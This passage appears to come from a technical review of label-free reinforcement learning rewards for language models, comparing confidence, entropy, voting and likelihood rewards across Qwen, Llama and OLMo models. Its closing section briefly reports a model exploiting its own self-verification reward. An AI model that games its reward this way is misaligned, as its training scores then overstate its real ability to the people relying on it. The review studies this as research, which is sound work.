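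Xu and colleagues also saw groups in which no response made a meaningful revision. GRPO still ranked these responses by small differences in the reward, and training eventually collapsed. To prevent this, they had the model check each group against basic requirements and discarded groups that failed.

In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models for creative writing by rewarding responses that made a reference text more probable than the other responses in the group did. They added a bonus when reflection, marked by words such as "wait", raised that probability further. Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score rose from 18.5 to 41.0. The reward accounts for only part of this increase, because before reinforcement learning they had fine-tuned the model on 20,000 reasoning samples generated with a larger model.

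*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) gives confidence a smaller role in training for storytelling. A separate reward model, trained to match human preferences, scores each response, and entropy only adjusts how much that response counts in training. A bad response that the storytelling model generated with high confidence counts 1.5 times as much as one it was unsure about, so training penalizes confidence that a pure confidence reward would reinforce.

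## How much depends on the base model?

Results depend heavily on the base model. With the same reward and training problems, one model can gain more than ten points in mathematics while another gets worse from the first updates. The training recipe also varies between studies, so it is hard to attribute these differences to the model alone.

### Base and instruct models under the same reward

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained five Qwen models on the 7,500 MATH problems, with self-certainty, token entropy and trajectory entropy as rewards in separate runs. Each update covered 128 problems with eight responses each, and the KL coefficient was 0.005. Runs lasted up to 80 updates, or about 1.4 passes through the data. The table gives MATH500 accuracy in percent for two of the rewards.

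| Starting model | Reward | Before | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Token entropy | 63.6 | 61.9 | 52.4 | collapsed | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
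| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Token entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

Qwen2.5-3B gained six points in 20 updates with self-certainty and then lost 13. Its instruct version declined from the start with all three rewards. With self-certainty, the instruct version's GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.0% to 74.5% after 80 updates. The mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on both benchmarks and kept most or all of its gains. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 26.5% to 77.9% with self-certainty and to 83.0% with token entropy.

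Zhang and colleagues conclude that confidence rewards help base models and do little for instruct models. The only direct test of this is their comparison of the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The paper also counts Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but they are probably the versions that Alibaba had already trained to reason. They solved 27% and 50% of the AIME 2025 problems before any further training, and the published responses of Qwen3-1.7B contain thousands of tokens of self-checking. If these are the reasoning versions, the largest gain on MATH500, 21 points for Qwen3-4B with token entropy, went to a model that had already been trained to reason. Prabhudesai and colleagues also improved several instruct models with token entropy, although they mostly trained on the test problems.

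The results for Qwen2.5-3B also conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who trained the same model on the same problems with self-certainty, the same batch size and the same stated KL coefficient. Their model's MATH500 accuracy ended at 61.2% after about 58 updates, compared with 49.6% after 60 in the later study. The two groups used different training software, and other settings may have differed too. Accuracy for the same base model differed by nearly 12 points between the two studies, so comparisons between models from different studies need caution.

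### Readable answers and token limits

Zhang and colleagues sorted the self-certainty model's MATH500 answers by whether they were right and whether they followed the required format. This breakdown shows most clearly where Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came from.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
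| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 |

The reported accuracy counts only the first column. In the first 20 updates that column grew by 28, but the total number of right answers went from 291 to 289. The whole gain came from formatting. At update 40 the reported accuracy was the same as before training, to within one answer, although the model now solved 30 fewer problems. (The paper prints the last total as 235 instead of 261, because it swaps the totals for right and wrong answers.)

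An instruct model already formats its answers correctly, so it has little to gain from better formatting and its loss of ability shows immediately. This could explain why the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B differ, even if the reward works equally well on both.

For the Qwen3 models, the obstacle was more often response length, which was capped at 3,072 tokens on MATH500. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a polynomial is divided by x² − 1. It reached the right answer, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, then used up the rest on whether to write it as 3 − 13x. After 40 updates with the token entropy reward, the model solved the problem in a short response and stopped. After 80 updates, it reduced the polynomial correctly but calculated 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x as −5x instead of −13x, and gave that answer without checking it.

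On AIME 2025 the limit was 20,480 tokens, so shorter responses helped less. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the group tested on 26 of the 30 problems. Qwen3-4B solved 13 of them before training with token entropy, 16 after 20 updates and 8 after 80. Over the same 80 updates, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 59.1% to 78.8%. The AIME sample is small and its problems are harder, but the contrast fits the idea that training mainly taught the model to finish within the shorter limit.

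Zhang and colleagues connect both the gains and the losses to 14 "transitional words", such as "but", "wait" and "maybe". Using fewer of them helps an underconfident model to finish, but using too few leaves it overconfident in its first attempt. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of these words in its responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. In both versions of Qwen2.5-3B it fell by more than half, mostly in the first 20 updates, when the base model improved and the other version declined. The loss of these words therefore cannot by itself explain why the base model improved.

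### Is initial entropy the cause?

The explanation that Zhang and colleagues prefer is entropy. A base model usually spreads its probability more widely than its instruct version, so there is more uncertainty for a confidence reward to remove. They prove, for a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, that all three rewards reduce entropy. The proof for self-certainty starts from the effect of one token's score θᵥ:

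∂ KL(U ‖ p) / ∂θᵥ = p(v) − 1/|V|

Increasing self-certainty thus raises the score of every token with more than the uniform probability and lowers the scores of the others. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.0333, 0.0333 and 0.0333, the changes are proportional to +0.65 for the first token and −0.217 for each of the others. The first token becomes even more likely, and entropy falls. This derivation assumes direct gradient ascent on self-certainty, which caused a collapse when Zhao and colleagues tried it. GRPO instead treats each response's self-certainty as a fixed reward and reinforces the responses with higher rewards, so the proof does not cover the procedure used in the experiments.

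The paper also cites an empirical formula from training with correct answers,

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. If a base model with an entropy of 0.812 and an instruct model with 0.377 had the same constants, the base model would stand to gain about 2.7 times as much from reducing entropy to zero. Under confidence rewards, however, performance eventually falls while entropy keeps falling, so the formula can describe only the early part of training.

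To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of a base and an instruct model:

merged weights = r · instruct weights + (1 − r) · base weights

They then trained each mixture with self-certainty. The paper shows the scores only in a graph and describes the outcomes in words.

| Share of the instruct model, r | Initial entropy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Significant gain |
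| 0.05 | 0.828 | Significant gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Significant gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Significant gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The pattern agrees with the entropy explanation, but mixing weights changes much more than entropy. A model that takes a fifth of its weights from the instruct version may also have learned to format its answers, which would remove the easiest source of improvement. The jump between r = 0.15 and r = 0.20 is also odd if entropy is the cause, because the two models' entropies differ by only 0.053. Counting format errors in each mixture before training would help to tell the two explanations apart.

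He et al. came closer to isolating the effect of entropy by varying the sampling temperature, which changes entropy without changing the model's weights. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse with the entropy rewards and when the reward was the probability of the whole response. With self-certainty as the reward, 1.2 kept entropy high but lowered accuracy, and 1.0 worked better. Entropy seems to affect how long training lasts, but the effect depends on the reward.

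### Training stage, size and generation

He and colleagues compared 11 Qwen and Llama models by training them on DAPO-17k with majority-vote rewards. They tracked reward accuracy during each run, which is the share of responses whose majority-vote reward matches the reward based on the correct answer.

He et al. conclude that entropy is a by-product of sharpening and cannot predict whether training will succeed. Their results seem at first to contradict the entropy explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already fine-tuned on reasoning samples, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout training. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B started with higher entropy, but its reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200. The base Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later.

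Zhang and colleagues mostly measured the gain in the first 20 updates, while He and colleagues measured how long a model trains before collapsing. A base model can gain more at first, because many of its answers are unreadable, and still collapse sooner. Zhang and colleagues' results show this pattern with trajectory entropy, where Qwen2.5-3B had collapsed by update 20 and its instruct version lasted past update 60.

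The effect of further training also differs between model families. The mathematics-specialized and reasoning-tuned Qwen models stayed stable, with average majority-vote rewards between 0.3 and 0.6. The base and instruct versions reached the maximum reward of 1 by step 180, which means that all their responses to each problem agreed. Instruction training therefore gave no lasting protection against this collapse. All the Llama versions eventually collapsed, first the base model, then the mathematics-specialized, fine-tuned and instruct versions in that order.

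In both pairs that He and colleagues compared, the smaller model lasted longer in training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and the 3B version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematics training, outlasted the 8B version by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to wrong rewards. Two pairs are a small sample, though, and another possible explanation is that a learning rate that suits a small model is too high for a larger one.

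Newer models did better, and Qwen3 was more stable than Qwen2.5 at similar sizes. He et al. suggest better-calibrated confidence as the reason, but Alibaba changed much else between the two generations.

### The Model Collapse Step

To compare how long models train before collapsing, He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority voting. At that point, nearly all responses agree on a wrong answer. A model that takes longer to collapse should have started with better judgment, and should therefore gain more from later training with correct answers.

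Across seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, the Model Collapse Step correlated strongly with the improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on DAPO-17k with correct answers, although the paper's text gives no correlation coefficient. It also predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate in 256 attempts and in one.

To save computing, He and colleagues used settings that speed up collapse, and the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same. The seven models then collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, or 662 steps in total. The paper estimates the cost as

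7,000 tokens × 8 responses × 662 steps × 32 problems ≈ 1.19 billion tokens

compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with correct answers, a saving by a factor of 5.6. Elsewhere the paper gives a default batch of 64 problems. If these runs used it as well, the factor would be 2.8.

The evidence is promising but limited. Three of the models collapsed by step 22 and the other four after step 110, so a strong correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. It would then be less useful for choosing between two similar models. AIME 2024 is also older than several of the models, and any model whose pretraining data included its problems could show unusually large gains.

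The measure, as He and colleagues define it, requires correct answers to the training problems because they are used to compute reward accuracy, although the paper says that none are needed. The collapse might be detectable in another way, such as by checking whether the model gives the same answer to unrelated problems. All these tests used majority voting, so they don't show whether the measure also predicts how a model will respond to self-certainty.

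### Failures in the Intuitor experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH with self-certainty, but its accuracy stayed close to zero. They think the model could not handle the chat-style prompt. The instruct version could, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% when trained with GRPO. The instruct model gained and the base model did not, which is the reverse of the pattern in *No Free Lunch*.

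A low starting score alone doesn't explain the failure. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 9.0% of MATH500 and almost none of GSM8K before training, but reached 53.0% and 71.1% afterward. Presumably some of its sampled responses were already proper solutions, which the reward could favour. If none of a model's responses answers the question, ranking them by confidence will not produce one that does.

The larger Qwen models failed for a different reason, the habit of going on to an unrelated problem after solving the given one. Zhao and colleagues got the runs to work with several changes at once:

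- The new prompt simply asked for a step-by-step solution. The old one told the model to think first and then put its final answer in a box.
- The learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.
- The number of responses per problem rose from seven to 16 according to the text, or to 14 according to the paper's table of settings.

The table of settings also gives a higher KL coefficient for these runs. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the 7B model improved briefly and then got worse, while at 1 × 10⁻⁶ it was stable. (For the smaller models, the main text gives 3 × 10⁻⁵ where the table gives 3 × 10⁻⁶, so one must be wrong.) More responses also helped, at least on Qwen2.5-3B, where increasing the number from seven to 14 raised MATH500 accuracy from 61.2% to 64.4%.

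These were the first settings the group tried, without a systematic search. Under the original recipe alone, self-certainty would have seemed not to work on Qwen2.5-7B, a model on which it later matched GRPO in mathematics. Some of the failures on other models may also be due to the training settings.

### Random rewards on Qwen models

A more serious doubt about the mathematics results is that most come from Qwen models, which can improve under rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards and measured the gain on MATH500.

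| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority voting | 27.1 |
| Correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, and rewarding wrong answers produced slightly more than random rewards did. Agarwal and colleagues had used the token entropy reward to raise the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark by 27 points. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that a large part of their gain may have been unrelated to confidence. Chandak and colleagues checked the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official ones. A low starting score would enlarge every figure in the table.

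According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, models from two other families, Llama and OLMo-2, improved little or got worse under the same random and wrong rewards. Even the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

*Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen behaviors learned in pretraining even if the reward is random. A clipping limit of 20% removes the gradient for raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. This ceiling is 0.024 for a token at 0.02, but 1.08 for a token at 0.9, where it never applies because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random rewards raise and lower each token's probability equally often, but clipping limits the increases only for less likely tokens, so likely tokens tend to gain. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the strengthened behaviors was reasoning in program code.

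This amounts to sharpening without a confidence reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change a model's entropy. But *Checking the Checkers* describes work that found the clipping effect too small to drive learning. In that work, random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

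Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with a random reward, giving each response an equal chance of earning 0 or 1. Its performance on MATH broke down, whereas self-certainty had raised it by seven points. Within their set-up, this is good evidence for their claim that the gains from self-certainty were not trivial, since a random reward could not have produced them. The result does not refute *Spurious Rewards*, which used a model with extra mathematics training and a different recipe. Jiang, Wang and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-3B improve on MATH after random rewards on open-ended instructions. Random rewards can therefore help or ruin the same model, depending on the recipe, so each study of confidence rewards needs its own random control. In code, Jin and colleagues ran such a control on two models and found that random rewards did about as well as confidence rewards.

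*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to study the starting model itself. In one experiment, a version of OLMo-2 trained for 500 steps on strings of random tokens, which contained no real problems and so could not have taught it any mathematics. Its final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. According to the paper, the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Training on identical responses and rewards also affected two versions of OLMo-2 differently.

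### Test problems seen in pretraining

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes a simpler reason for the success of Qwen models: they had already seen the test problems. As *Checking the Checkers* reports, the study gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* adds that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation sets of MATH are so similar.

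Contamination would make a confidence reward look better than it is, because the model is likely to be most confident in an answer it has memorized, and sharpening makes the model give that answer more often. On a new problem of the same difficulty, the model's most confident answer may well be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues answer this concern with a run on OLMo-2, in which self-certainty raised the MATH500 score by seven points, almost exactly as much as GRPO did. OLMo-2's training data is public and can be searched for the test problems, but the paper reports no such search, so they may be present. Even so, if random rewards do little for OLMo-2, as the review reports, then neither clipping nor general practice explains the gain, and the model's confidence probably carried some information about which answers were right.

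Contamination also cannot explain the failures. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B and so was presumably trained on the same problems, yet it got worse from the start.

### Which explanation fits best?

For ordinary base models, formatting explains most of the early gain. The most direct evidence is a count of right answers regardless of format, which shows no improvement in problem-solving for Qwen2.5-3B. That count covers only one model under one reward, so the result may not hold for others, and Prabhudesai and colleagues did find gains beyond those from a format reward. High initial entropy often accompanies bad formatting, so it may predict the early gain without causing it.

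Later results depend more on whether the model's confident answers are right. In both studies that compared Qwen models, the mathematics-specialized ones lasted longest, which would be expected if extra training in a subject makes confident answers in it more reliable. Familiarity with the test problems could also make those answers more reliable, but this benefit does not extend to new problems. Qwen2.5-Math models are both well trained in mathematics and heavily exposed to MATH, so the two effects cannot be separated using MATH500 results.

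A fairly small experiment could separate the explanations. Before training, researchers would measure each model's entropy, its share of unreadable answers, and how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one to the same problem. They would then train each model twice, once with a confidence reward and once with a random one, and test on problems written after the models' release. If entropy matters most, a model's initial entropy should predict its gains even among models with equally readable answers.

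This implies that a model's record in mathematics is a poor guide to other tasks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's confidence may be reliable on algebra but mostly unreliable on drug interactions. Researchers would need to check whether higher confidence goes with correct answers on the new task, and a small set of questions with known answers would be enough for a first look.

### Larger models

Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters. They leave models with hundreds of billions to future research and expect scaling up to require regular updates to the confidence scores. The evidence on size is mixed so far. In their experiments, self-certainty did better relative to GRPO on larger models, but only after they changed the training recipe. In He and colleagues' experiments, the larger model of each pair collapsed sooner.

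The explanations also imply different results for the most capable current models, which have had extensive instruction training and reinforcement learning. These models rarely fail to format an answer and probably have low entropy on routine questions, so the early gains from both sources should be small. If agreement between confidence and correctness matters most, they could still improve on hard problems where they are most confident in the right answer but reach it in only some attempts. They would gain little on problems they always solve, and could get worse on those they consistently get wrong.

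## Which changes to the reward help outside mathematics?

The most promising change outside mathematics is to have the model judge its own outputs against written criteria, which improved fiction and answers to health questions in one study. Changes that add no outside information have brought small or uneven gains. On code, training on confidence first and correctness afterwards has not beaten training on correctness alone. No reward based on a reference answer clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on long answers in one comparison, although much longer training did in another study.

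### Voting across two views of a question

Co-rewarding, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is a form of majority voting in which the vote comes from different responses than the ones it scores. Co-rewarding-I works as follows:

1. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each training question without changing its meaning.
2. The model in training writes eight responses to each wording.
3. The most frequent answer to the reworded question serves as the answer key for the original question, and vice versa.
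4. GRPO updates the model on both sets of responses.

The exchange matters only when the two votes differ. Suppose five of the eight responses to the original question end in 12 and three in 15, while the reworded question gets five 15s and three 12s. Ordinary voting would reinforce 12 on the original question and 15 on the reworded one. Co-rewarding-I instead rewards the minority answer to each question, so training doesn't strengthen either accidental majority. But if a model gives the same wrong answer to every question, both votes agree and the exchange has no effect. In one failure under ordinary voting, the model correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. Co-rewarding-I stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k.

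Co-rewarding-II takes the vote from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes slowly. After each update,

new teacher weights = α · old teacher weights + (1 − α) · current model weights

where α rises from 0.99 toward 0.9999. On this schedule, the starting model still makes up about 37% of the teacher after a run of 200 updates, so a new bad habit takes a long time to reach the answer key. Training stayed stable on both sets of problems. Co-rewarding-III combines the two ideas.

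All three versions need answers that a program can compare. Zhang and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their results on other tasks measure transfer. The clearest gains were on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge. The table gives MMLU-Pro accuracy in percent.

| Starting model and training problems | Before | Self-certainty | Token entropy | Majority voting | Co-rewarding-I | Co-rewarding-II | GRPO |
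|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 47.2 | 48.9 | 49.9 | 54.4 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO-14k | 47.2 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 31.1 | 33.3 | 33.5 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 34.3 |
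| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 31.1 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 33.8 |

On the Qwen models, Co-rewarding-II scored three to six points higher than self-certainty, far more than the standard error of about 0.45. Plain majority voting achieved much of the same gain, though, and Co-rewarding-II beat it by more than two points only on Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO-14k. On LiveCodeBench, Co-rewarding-II beat self-certainty by three to four points in three of these six comparisons, but never beat token entropy or majority voting by more than 1.5 points. Its instruction-following scores were mixed.

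Co-rewarding-I's gains seem to come mostly from more varied questions rather than from exchanging votes. In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the original and reworded MATH questions together, with an ordinary vote for each. It scored 59.5% on MMLU-Pro, close to Co-rewarding-I's 60.0%, and did slightly better on LiveCodeBench (31.9% to 30.8%). In Co-rewarding-II, updating the teacher mattered. With a frozen teacher, the same model scored 51.9% on MMLU-Pro after training on MATH, below its score before training.

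### Rewarding small gradients

A reward that doesn't compare answers could be used directly on code or essays. Wen and colleagues propose one called VIGOR, based on how much training on each response would change the model's weights.

For each of eight responses to a prompt, the software calculates the average negative log-probability of the tokens and then its gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient shows how to change each weight to make the response more probable. The software applies no such change and keeps only the gradient's length, or norm, ‖g‖. The score for a response of T tokens is

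score = −√T · ‖g‖

The software then ranks the eight scores and replaces them with evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1, which GRPO uses as usual.

VIGOR is closely related to a confidence reward because tokens to which the model gave high probability contribute little to the gradient's norm. For a single token y, the gradient with respect to the model's scores is p(v) for every other token v and p(y) − 1 for y itself. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the model produces the likely one, the norm is 0.014. If both have a probability of 0.5, it is 0.71. The full gradient also depends on activity inside the network, so VIGOR uses more than the output probabilities.

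The factor √T corrects for response length. Gradients from different tokens partly cancel when averaged, so longer responses have smaller gradient norms. Wen and colleagues measured an average norm of about 180 for responses of 250 tokens and 90 for responses of 1,000. Multiplying by √T gives about 2,850 in both cases. Without the correction, Qwen2.5-3B's responses grew very long, and its score fell to zero on both code benchmarks.

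The correction still rewards padding a response with predictable text. Since g is the sum of the token gradients divided by T, the score equals minus the norm of that sum divided by √T. Tokens the model is certain of add almost nothing to the sum but still increase T, so they raise the score. This may be why repetition was about as common with VIGOR as with self-certainty, and more common than with GRPO.

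The table compares the two rewards on tasks other than mathematics, in percent. Wen and colleagues did not include an entropy reward.

| Model and training | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 9.6 | 24.4 | 36.9 | 28.3 |
| MATH, self-certainty | 14.9 | 38.7 | 24.5 | 29.1 |
| MATH, VIGOR | 15.9 | 40.0 | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| CodeContests, self-certainty | 11.5 | 39.4 | 29.1 | 30.0 |
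| CodeContests, VIGOR | 11.7 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 2.0 | 17.4 | 47.2 | 35.9 |
| MATH, self-certainty | 19.8 | 57.2 | 43.0 | 34.9 |
| MATH, VIGOR | 24.5 | 56.4 | 43.1 | 37.0 |

VIGOR's lead of about 49 problems on LiveCodeBench with the 7B model is probably real. VIGOR also damaged the 3B model's general knowledge much less, though every trained model in the table lost some. When training used programming problems, VIGOR had no advantage on code. Wen and colleagues suggest that a program's correctness often depends on a discrete choice of algorithm, which a smooth quantity such as the gradient norm may not reflect.

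Part of VIGOR's success comes from the ranking step, which any confidence reward could use. Adding this step to self-certainty closed 1.5 points of its 3.3-point gap with VIGOR in mathematics on the 7B model. Wen and colleagues did not report the same test on code and left open whether VIGOR suits long-form writing or dialogue.

### Confidence first, correctness afterwards

If confidence rewards help early in training and do harm later, a developer could start with one and then switch to rewarding correct answers. Zhao and colleagues tried this in mathematics. Training with self-certainty and then GRPO scored 0.672 on MATH500, compared with 0.644 for two epochs of GRPO.

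On code, Jin and colleagues found no such benefit. They took models trained with self-certainty for different numbers of updates and trained each for 40 more with GRPO. The model that started from update 50 scored 15.1% on their LiveCodeBench v5 problems, against 15.4% for GRPO from scratch. The models that started from updates 80 and 105 scored 12.5% and 12.0%.

The two studies may not conflict. The gain on MATH500 is 14 problems out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gain could be due to chance. The baseline was also weak. If the model was Qwen2.5-3B, as seems likely from the scores, one epoch of GRPO had already reached 0.636, so the second epoch added less than a point. By then the model probably had little left to learn through GRPO from problems it solved every time.

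If the difference is real, the starting models could explain it. A base model has to learn to finish its answers in a readable form, and a short period of confidence training before GRPO can teach that. The distilled model of Jin and colleagues could already reason at length, and confidence training removed much of that reasoning. It also made the sampled programs more alike, which leaves GRPO fewer groups with both passing and failing programs to learn from.

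This loss of variety can't be the whole explanation, because other rewards reduced entropy just as much and did less lasting damage. After 105 updates with token entropy, GRPO reached 14.8% and was still improving, compared with 15.1% when it started from update 50. With probability disparity, the two scores were 14.2% and 14.6%. Jin and colleagues write in their main text that GRPO cannot recover the performance of late checkpoints, but only self-certainty showed a large difference between the two starting points.

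Jin and colleagues nevertheless suggest confidence training as a warm-up, so that fewer problems with test cases are needed. Forty GRPO updates of 64 problems each use at most 2,560 problems with tests, while 100 updates use 6,400. But the self-certainty model had already scored 15.2% at update 50, before the switch to GRPO, so the 40 GRPO updates that followed did not raise its accuracy. A fair estimate of the reduction would also need the score of a model trained with GRPO from scratch for 40 updates.

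### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some rewards, such as the one Xu and colleagues studied for long-form answers, depend on the probability the model assigns to a known good answer after its reasoning. These rewards can be used for long answers because no program has to check the model's own answer. They are not label-free, however, because every training question needs a reference answer.

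Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several versions. For a reference answer whose n tokens have the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the main ones are

VeriFree reward = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

RLPR-style reward = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

log-probability reward = log p₁ + … + log pₙ

VeriFree, which uses the probability of the entire answer as its reward, breaks down when answers are long. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.4, the product is about 10⁻⁸⁰. If better reasoning raised each probability to 0.45, the product would be about 10⁻⁶⁹, still effectively zero. The other two rewards would increase noticeably, with the average probability rising from 0.40 to 0.45 and the log-probability from −183 to −160.

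With the log-probability reward, the optimizer reinforces the reasoning and also directly raises the probability of the reference answer, as supervised fine-tuning does. The group trained two instruct models on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. They measured the perplexity of the reference answer, which is e raised to its average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity is better. The table also gives the length of the reasoning, including a few formatting tokens.

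| Training | Llama-3.2-3B perplexity | Reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5-3B perplexity | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 134 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers, no reasoning | 2.56 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |
| Log-probability reward | 2.56 | 14 | 2.44 | 17 |
| RLPR-style reward | 2.59 | 9 | 2.46 | 15 |
| VeriFree reward | 4.84 | 59 | 3.66 | 17 |

The log-probability reward matched fine-tuning because the models stopped reasoning and learned to produce the reference answers directly, which is nearly what fine-tuning does. On a set of mathematical proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank in the same way, from 474 tokens to nine. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with more probable reference answers even before training, so training favored shorter reasoning from the start. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but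 made the results worse.

One possible reason is that the words of a long answer depend mostly on the words just before them, as Xu and colleagues found for revised scientific paragraphs. Reasoning can then improve only a small part of the score. Longer training might still help. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite work on JEPO, a refinement of the log-probability reward, in which training about ten times as long eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers. Perplexity is also a weak measure of usefulness, since a good answer worded differently from the reference doesn't improve it.

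The log-probability reward punishes confident mistakes heavily, which would be valuable in medicine. If the correct answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a reward equal to that probability barely changes, but the log-probability reward falls from −4.6 to −9.2. On MATH, Llama was about as accurate with this reward as with correctness rewards, and its perplexity on the correct answers was 2.2 instead of 13.9. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test this on medical questions.

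### Letting the model check its own work

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose a model must write an expression that uses 2, 7 and 9 to make 65. Finding 7 × 9 + 2 may take several attempts, but checking it takes one multiplication and one addition. The model might write 7 × 9 − 2 with high confidence at every token, and a confidence reward would then favour it. If the model has to calculate the result, it gets 61 and can reject the expression. A reward based on this check can use information that was missing when the model wrote the answer.

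He and colleagues tested this on Countdown puzzles, using 4,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. After the model wrote a solution, they prompted it again to judge whether the solution was correct and used its verdict as the reward. Both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base reached higher accuracy with this reward than with the trajectory entropy reward. The instruct version of the 1.7B model improved from above 60% to above 80% with either of two verification prompts, whereas the base version succeeded with only one.

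Around update 200, the share of correct verdicts fell as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered and settled above 0.5. He et al. see the recovery as a sign of resistance to reward hacking, but the share can rise without any improvement in checking. If 80% of the solutions are correct, a checker that approves everything is right 80% of the time. The solutions also kept improving, which is more convincing evidence of resistance.

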